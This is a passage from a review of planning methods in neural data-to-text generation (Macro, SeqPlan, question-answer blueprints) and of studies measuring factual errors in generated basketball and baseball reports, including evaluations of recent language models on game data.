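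Puduppully and Lapata take the comparison as support for explicit planning, which seems right for basketball, though the gap there may be partly due to the comparison system. Human reports often mention players outside the top four, who are missing from that system's input, and a network trained to write about missing players learns to make up their statistics. Macro's writer doesn't have this problem, since its training plans contain every player that the matching procedure found in the report.

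### SeqPlan: choosing the next paragraph after writing the last

Macro still fixes its entire plan before generating any text, and for baseball its decoder has to attend to a plan of about 3,100 tokens. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (Puduppully, Fu and Lapata, 2022) addresses both problems with a system called SeqPlan. It chooses a plan for one paragraph, writes the paragraph, then chooses the next plan based on all the plans and text so far, until the planner picks an end marker. This answers the objection that in NCP the text already written had no influence on what came next. While writing a paragraph, the decoder attends to and copies from only that paragraph's plan.

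If *z*ₜ is the plan for paragraph *t* and *y*ₜ its text, the probability of a report together with its plans is a product over all paragraphs:

p(*y*, *z* | candidates) = ∏ₜ p(*z*ₜ | earlier plans and paragraphs, candidates) × p(*y*ₜ | *z*ₜ, earlier plans and paragraphs, candidates)

The first factor is the planner and the second the writer. SeqPlan treats the plans as latent variables, meaning quantities that the training data do not show and that the model has to infer. As with NCP, nobody can sum over all possible plans, so the researchers train a third component, the inference network, to guess the plan of a paragraph after reading it. The training objective has these parts:

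- a reward for the writer when the human paragraph is probable under the guessed plan;
- a penalty when the planner, which has not seen the paragraph, assigns different probabilities to the candidates than the inference network, which has;
- a reward for the inference network when it gives a high probability to the reference plan.

Together the first two form a lower bound on the log probability of the human report. The third uses the same reference plans as Macro. Puduppully and colleagues call it essential for stable training, so the plans are latent only in a weak sense. The writer also receives mostly reference plans early in training, but their share falls steadily to zero.

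| System | RotoWire relation precision | RotoWire selection F-score | MLB relation precision | MLB selection F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro | 97.6 | 42.9 | 94.4 | 46.8 |
| SeqPlan | 97.6 | 39.9 | 95.9 | 47.8 |
| SeqPlan, parts trained separately | 97.5 | 38.9 | 95.9 | 45.6 |
| SeqPlan, random plans | 80.2 | 18.9 | 90.9 | 33.3 |

With full training data, SeqPlan is no more faithful than Macro in basketball and slightly more so in baseball. Training the planner and the writer separately gives almost the same precision, so joint training doesn't explain the text's accuracy, though it helps somewhat with selecting content. In baseball, even randomly chosen paragraph plans give a precision of 90.9, although the resulting reports include little of what the journalists covered. In basketball, random plans lower precision by 17 points. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that basketball reports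 follow a formula (result, top scorers, next match) that Macro can learn without seeing the text.

SeqPlan has a clear advantage when data are scarce. Trained on 10% of the baseball reports, it reaches a relation precision of 85.7, compared with 57.5 for Macro. On 10% of RotoWire, about 340 reports, the scores are 92.1 and 47.1. On a German version of RotoWire with 242 training reports, they are 91.8 and 49.7, though these two are less certain because the German extractor has a bug that leaves out some numbers. Puduppully and colleagues attribute the gap to Macro having to learn which stretch of a long plan belongs to which paragraph, while SeqPlan is given each paragraph with its own plan. That seems plausible, but they did not report small-data results for the separately trained version, so it is unclear how much joint training contributes there.

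### Counting errors by hand

For both systems, crowdworkers compared sentences with the game's tables and counted supported and contradicted facts. The studies covered 20 games per dataset, with four sentences from each report and three raters. These are the averages:

| Text | RotoWire supported | RotoWire contradicted | MLB supported | MLB contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 3.63 | 0.07 | 3.59 | 0.14 |
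| Template | 7.57 | 0.08 | 4.21 | 0.04 |
| Encoder-decoder | 3.92 | 0.91 | 3.42 | 0.72 |
| ENT | not tested | not tested | 3.71 | 0.73 |
| Macro | 4.00 | 0.27 | 3.76 | 0.25 |
| SeqPlan | 4.84 | 0.17 | 3.68 | 0.19 |

Macro and SeqPlan have significantly fewer contradicted facts than the encoder-decoder in both sports. They don't differ significantly from each other or from the journalists. With 20 games, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that they match the journalists, and Macro's basketball figure is almost four times as high as the journalists' figure.

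More importantly, the researchers told the raters to ignore unsupported facts. In one sample from Macro, the Tampa Bay Rays complete a three-game sweep of the Boston Red Sox, "who have won six of their last seven overall", which is impossible for a team that has just lost three in a row. But the tables cover only one game, so a rater who follows the instructions skips the claim. The low counts in the last two rows therefore show that these systems seldom contradict the table, but they don't measure how much the systems invent.

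In 2023, four outside teams repeated parts of the Macro study on basketball, with the original materials and help from Puduppully and Lapata, and two of them repeated the fact count. González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and Bugarín-Diz (2023), in *Some lessons learned reproducing human evaluation of a data-to-text system*, found the fewest contradicted facts in Macro's reports (0.55 per sentence). The journalists' reports (0.66) and the template system's (0.90) had both done better than Macro's in the original study. Macro's lead was significant only over the encoder-decoder (1.95). Watson and Gkatzia (2023), in *Unveiling NLG Human-Evaluation Reproducibility*, found no system that differed significantly from Macro in contradicted facts. Their raters counted 1.36 contradicted facts per sentence even for the template system, which copies its statistics from the table, and 1.53 for the journalists.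 Agreement between raters was close to zero. The second result probably reflects careless crowdwork more than Macro's accuracy, but it leaves the original finding with limited independent support.

The other two teams repeated the comparisons of whole reports for grammar, coherence and repetition. In the original basketball study, the template system came last on all three, and Macro did about as well as the other neural systems. Van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2023), in *How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?*, found the template system best on all three. Arvan and Parde (2023), in *Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, got scores that correlated strongly with the originals (0.90), but found too little evidence to call Macro superior. Rater agreement was low in both repeats, so claims about style are weakly supported.

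### Following the plan and still getting it wrong

Macro's texts follow their plans closely. When Puduppully and Lapata recovered macro plans from its basketball reports and compared them with the plans it had been given, the scores for both content and order were above 98%. In baseball they were above 94% for content and 89% for order. This comparison tests whether the planned players and events appear in the planned order, but not whether the statements about them are true.

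One baseball report, for instance, has Brandon Moss hitting a run-scoring single "off Alan Embree". The pitcher was Joe Blanton, and Embree came in for the next play of the same half-inning. Both names were in the paragraph plan, so the sentence is false even though it follows the plan. Puduppully and Lapata attribute the error to attention being spread too thinly over a long plan. SeqPlan used shorter inputs but still made factual errors. From a 360-token paragraph plan, it gave Torii Hunter three hits instead of two.

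In a basketball report, Macro wrote that the Lakers and the Jazz both shot 30 percent from three-point range, but the Lakers shot 24 percent. Puduppully and Lapata think the network assigned little probability to such a low number at that point in the sentence, so it copied the Jazz's figure instead. A macro plan can't prevent this error because it supplies all the statistics of both teams without specifying which number goes where. NCP's plans were more specific, but its decoder still confused the two teams' records.

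Some errors don't come from the plan. RotoWire reports usually end with each team's next game, which isn't in the table, and the systems learned to write such endings. To count errors of this kind, Puduppully and colleagues ran the best automatic checker from the 2021 competition on the basketball reports. It found about 2.6 wrong numbers per report for Macro and 2.7 for SeqPlan, against 7.9 for NCP and 5.9 for ENT, so planning by paragraph did reduce these errors. It also found 4.6 wrong names per report for Macro and 6.6 for SeqPlan, counting teams and days of the week as names. Most of these came from invented fixtures. Although both systems have a relation precision of 97.6, SeqPlan gets more names wrong because it tends to make up a next game for both teams, while Macro usually does so for only one.

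## 2019 to 2026: independent error checks and planning in large language models

Invented fixtures are part of a wider problem with the human reports used for training. Wang found that about 40% of the content of those reports doesn't correspond to any record in the RotoWire tables. For 30 of the reports, Wang sorted the statements without a matching record by hand:

| Kind of statement | Share |
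|---|---|
| Earlier games and career figures, such as a winning streak | 43.9% |
| A team's schedule, such as its next opponent | 21.0% |
| Events during the game, such as a winning shot in the last second | 14.7% |
| Judgements, such as that one player carried the team | 14.7% |
| Combined figures for several players | 5.7% |

A system could use the table to work out some of the statements in the last two rows, so the share it would have to invent is somewhat below 40%.

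### How such text teaches a model to invent

In one of the reports, on a Houston Rockets win over the Denver Nuggets, the journalist wrote that Houston had won two games in a row and that Dwight Howard was back after missing 11 games with a knee injury. The table contains neither fact, but training still rewards the network for giving "2" and "11" a high probability at those points. If nothing in the input helps predict a number, the network can only learn how often each number follows such words. Suppose 40% of the streaks in the training reports are two games long, 30% are three, and the rest are longer. The network then does best in training by giving "2" a probability of 0.4, whichever team it is writing about. When it later searches for the most probable text, it will tend to write "2" every time.

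A plan doesn't prevent this. NCP's plan can contain only records from the input data, and Houston's streak isn't one of them. The decoder learns to write such numbers anyway, as it did with the free throws missing from the Celtics–Pacers plan.

### Training on cleaned reports

Wang tried to remove these statements and called the resulting dataset RotoWire-FG, for "fact grounding". A program matched the numbers in each report to records, using hand-written rules to identify the type of statistic and to link "he" to the last player named. It kept a run of sentences about one player or team if at least one number in it matched, so some unsupported claims will have survived. Wang estimates that 98% of the matches were correct and that the program found 95% of those it should have. Both figures are higher than those for the extractor that produced NCP's reference plans.

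Wang also added half-time scores and other totals to the tables, along with games from 2017 to 2019. The final dataset has about 7,500 reports averaging 206 words, down from 337.

To test the cleaning separately, Wang retrained three systems on cleaned versions of the original reports and scored them on the original test games. These are their relation precision scores, in percent:

| System | Original reports | Cleaned reports |
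|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 74.80 | 79.88 |
| NCP | 87.47 | 91.46 |
| ENT | 91.87 | 93.09 |

(ENT's first score is lower than in the 2019 paper because Wang used corrected scoring code.)

Cleaning removed almost a third of NCP's wrong facts. On the validation games it raised NCP's relation precision from 87.51 to 90.20, while perfect plans had raised it only to 89.21. This gain is surprisingly large, since relation precision ignores streaks and fixtures. Wang argues that numbers without a source in the table make it harder for the model to learn when to copy and from where, which seems plausible.

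On the full RotoWire-FG dataset, NCP reached 94.2%, or 95.7% with an extra training task in which the network had to assign each number in the text to the right entry of the plan. But when Wang read the reports on 30 games, 11.8% of NCP's sentences made a wrong claim, as did 8.9% with the extra task. Only about 3% of the sentences in either version had no basis in the table. In one wrong claim, the Miami Heat "force 20 turnovers from the Sixers", but the 20 turnovers were Miami's own. Clean training data can't rule out this kind of error, because the number is in the table.

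### Twenty errors per report

The crowdworkers in the Edinburgh studies saw single sentences and ignored unsupported facts. Thomson and Reiter, at the University of Aberdeen, instead had people read whole reports and mark everything untrue. Their 2020 study used seven reports from each of three systems: the 2017 system, NCP, and a system by Rebuffel and colleagues with an encoder that groups statistics by player and team.

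They chose their annotators carefully. Eighteen crowdworkers attempted a trial task that required them to find at least 70% of the known errors in a report. Ten made no effort and four failed. Three of the four who passed took the job, and all three regularly played or watched basketball. They could look up the games online, and each report took them about 25 minutes. Thomson and Reiter combined the three sets of marks by majority, using these categories:

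- **Number:** a wrong figure, in digits or words.
- **Name:** a wrong person, team, place or day of the week.
- **Word:** another wrong word, such as "led" for a player who wasn't the top scorer.
- **Context:** a statement that misleads because of what surrounds it, as when a report lists a Phoenix player straight after a Memphis player, as if they were teammates.
- **Not checkable:** a claim that would take too long to check or that nobody could check.
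- **Other:** anything else.

The annotators found 418 errors in the 21 reports, which averaged 289 words, or about 20 errors per report. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 wrong words. They counted only statements that were false in the real world, so the counts leave out some unfaithful statements, such as an invented fixture that happened to be right.

For a 2021 competition, Thomson and Reiter had the same people annotate 90 reports, and they published a breakdown by system for 60 of them. The totals for 2021 below are the sums of the published error types. All figures are errors per report:

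| System | 2020, all errors | 2021, all errors | 2021, numbers | 2021, names | 2021, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and colleagues | 20.3 | 24.3 | 10.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| NCP | 20.9 | 19.3 | 7.9 | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Rebuffel and colleagues | 15.0 | 17.5 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

NCP did not improve on the 2017 system in the small sample, but it made about a fifth fewer errors in the larger one. The automatic scores had suggested a bigger improvement, from about eight wrong facts per report to five. Annotators also found about four times as many errors in NCP's reports as the extractor behind those scores did. Thomson and Reiter caution that they did not design the 2020 study to compare systems, and each system's reports covered different games. Still, all three systems made far more errors than Thomson and Reiter estimate a publisher would accept, which is less than one per report.

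The name errors fit Wang's diagnosis. In the 60 reports, 290 of the 317 wrong names were teams or days of the week. Name errors rose sharply in the last sentence, where the systems usually invented the next game.

### What automatic checkers can find

Annotation of this quality costs about $30 per report, so the competition was for cheaper methods. Four teams entered, and Thomson and Reiter tested the teams' methods on 30 reports with 622 errors. The best fully automatic checker came from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University. It uses rules to write true sentences about the game, picks out those most similar to the sentence being checked, and has a language model compare that sentence with them to mark its errors.

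This checker found 69% of the errors, and 76% of the errors it reported were real. It caught 78% of the wrong numbers and 75% of the wrong names, but only 51% of the wrong words and no context errors. A team from Laval University had one person review a program's suggestions. Together they found 84% of the errors, and 88% of the errors they reported were real.

Puduppully and colleagues used the Charles checker to count errors in Macro's and SeqPlan's reports. When the checker looks for wrong numbers, its misses and false alarms roughly cancel out. It counted 7.9 wrong numbers per report for NCP, the same as the human annotators found in their sample. Its count of about 2.6 for Macro is therefore credible, though false alarms may make up more of the total when a system makes fewer real errors.

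All the automatic methods missed the same 84 errors, and only 27 of these were simple ones such as a statistic credited to the wrong player. Others involved comparisons ("out-scoring the Kings 28-28") or claims that a player was the "only other" one to reach ten points, which require checking the whole team and everything the report has already mentioned. Thomson and Reiter expect such errors to make up a larger share as systems get better at avoiding the simple ones.

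### Plans made of questions and answers

By 2022, researchers were building text generators on language models already trained on large amounts of text. Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, including Lapata, adapted planning to such models in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (2022). They worked on summarising text, which has no data records for a plan to list, so their plan, or "blueprint", is a sequence of questions with answers. The blueprint for a short text about a Ford sports car begins with "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" and the answer "Ford".

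Like RotoWire, the training data contained no plans. Narayan and colleagues had one model generate many questions from each human summary and discarded those that a question-answering model did not answer as intended. They then split the summary into short claims and kept at most one question for each, preferring questions whose answers came near the end of the claim, where new information usually appears. For the Mustang text, this reduced 18 questions to four.

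They fine-tuned several versions of LongT5, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The end-to-end version writes the whole blueprint and then the summary, while the multi-task version writes only the answers before the summary. The iterative version plans and writes one sentence at a time, much as SeqPlan does with paragraphs. For comparison, they also built a two-stage version that, like NCP, completes the blueprint as a separate task before writing the summary. Unlike NCP's decoder, all four versions can use the source while writing.

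To measure faithfulness, they had another model judge whether the source text implies each sentence of the summary. These are the percentages of sentences that passed:

| Version | Answers from web pages | Wikipedia introductions | TV episode summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 |
| Two-stage | 61.4 | 49.7 | 1.2 |
| End-to-end | 83.6 | 60.6 | 8.5 |
| Multi-task | 83.4 | 52.1 | 9.6 |
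| Iterative | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 |

Iterative planning gave the best result on all three tasks, with a large gain for TV episodes and a small one for web pages. The two-stage version did worse than no plan, which Narayan and colleagues attributed to poor blueprints. A blueprint is generated text, so it can contain a false answer, which the summary then repeats. NCP's planner did not have this problem because it could only choose among true records. The very low scores for TV episodes may partly reflect the measure, since dialogue often conveys the plot only indirectly.

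*Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024), which Lapata also co-wrote, extends blueprints to text that cites its sources. One version generates the blueprint's questions, and another copies them from the input.

### Tests of planning in 2025

An undergraduate project that Lapata supervised brought blueprints back to table-to-text generation. Haussmann (2025), in *The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation*, fine-tuned small language models to describe a table in one sentence, in English and other languages including Swahili and Yorùbá. A separate model, trained on human judgements, scored how well the table supported each sentence. With blueprints, the English score rose from 0.513 to 0.523. The multilingual score fell from 0.552 to 0.542 with translated blueprints and to 0.525 with English ones.

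The English gain is only 0.01, from a model trained on 902 examples, and no human raters confirmed it. Haussmann considers it significant because the scores vary within a narrow range. He attributes the multilingual results to translation errors and to models that did not follow their blueprints. The models also wrote phrases like "increased from 15 percent to 15 percent", where the number may be correct but the comparison makes no sense.

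Researchers at Amazon and the University of Edinburgh found no clear benefit from planning for longer texts. In *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts*, Grenander, Varia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, to summarise short stories and TV episodes. They compared summaries written without a plan with summaries based on blueprints, on lists of the main events, or on both. The automatic measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results, so two of the researchers checked summaries of five stories claim by claim. The stories supported 75% of the claims in summaries written without a plan and 68% to 78% of those in summaries written with one, depending on the version.

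The summaries followed their plans when the model wrote both together. With event lists, over 90% of the points in the plan appeared in the summary. But the plans contained false statements about as often as the summaries did. Grenander and colleagues then replaced the model's event lists with lists written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, and the share of supported claims rose from 74% to 85%. Claude had written these lists from the human summaries, so this test resembles the one of NCP with reference plans and doesn't show that Claude could plan equally well from the story alone. Claude did worse when asked to write a plan and then a summary than when it wrote the summary directly.

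A third test seems to favour planning strongly. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval*, had language models rewrite 166 research papers, Wikipedia articles and blog posts from summaries of their sections. In one condition the model wrote the whole text at once, and in the other it wrote section by section, with the earlier sections in view. GPT-4o got these scores out of 100 on research papers:

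| Method | Follows the plan | Avoids repetition | Reaches the required length | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 82 | 82 | 21 | 61 |
| Section by section | 87 | 66 | 93 | 82 |

The average score rose only because the length score improved, while the repetition score got worse. The model received the section summaries in both conditions, so *LongEval* tests writing in stages more than it tests planning. None of its measures checks the text against facts in a source.

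The differences between these tasks explain much of the disagreement. A one-sentence description of a table leaves little to plan. A research paper is too long for most models to write in one go, so dividing the work helps them reach the required length. Summarising a story tests faithfulness most directly, but the planner has to interpret the story correctly before it can write a correct plan, and a small model makes mistakes at that stage too. Planning was easier for NCP and Macro because the table supplied the content of their plans. The results for stories are therefore only weak evidence against planning from tables.

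### Language models on game data

In October 2026, *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* compared ordinary language models, which write one word at a time, with diffusion models, which fill in a text over several passes. The models described Wikipedia tables from the ToTTo dataset. Texts closer to the human references were not consistently more faithful to the tables, so the weakness of BLEU that Wiseman and colleagues described in 2017 also affects the evaluation of newer kinds of model.

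ToTTo descriptions are only a sentence long. A closer successor to the RotoWire studies is Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, who gave two language models the complete play-by-play data of 30 basketball games, with more than 450 plays per game. The models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, received instructions but no training on game reports. The researchers tested three input formats: the original play descriptions, a table with one row per play, and JSON, a format that gives every detail of a play its own label. One researcher then marked all the errors in the 180 reports. These are the averages per 100 words:

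| Input | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 2.17 | 2.14 |

JSON cut the errors by about two thirds but made the input five to six times as long. Structure isn't the only difference between the inputs, because the original descriptions abbreviate first names ("L. James"), which Sundararajan and colleagues name as one cause of wrong names. A second annotator checked nine of the reports and agreed with the first on 80% of the errors overall and 96% of the wrong numbers, but on only 31% of the cases of subjective wording, such as "pivotal moment", which the study also counted as errors.

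Across all formats, Llama made 1.82 number errors per 100 words and Qwen made 0.93. Llama often tried to calculate scoring runs, and in one case it reported a 10–0 run when the two teams had scored 6 and 7 points. Each model made about 1.3 errors per 100 words when describing events, such as calling a jump shot a layup. Both sometimes credited stars with other players' baskets, such as naming LeBron James instead of Dalton Knecht. *Moneyball with LLMs* (Upadhyay, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difficulty in the reverse task, building tables from long sports narratives, where keeping track of many players and teams was a main bottleneck.

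Claims the annotator couldn't check were rare, at about 0.05 per 100 words. One likely reason is that these models had not been fine-tuned on reports full of streaks and fixtures, so most of their errors were misreadings of data they had. The 2020 annotators found about 7 errors per 100 words in the older systems' reports, but the comparison is rough because the data and annotation rules were different. Even with JSON, the two models made around ten errors per report, well above Thomson and Reiter's limit of one.

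Both models date from 2024, as do GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Phi-3.5-mini in the planning tests. The models in use at the end of 2026 are much newer and may make far fewer errors on the same data.
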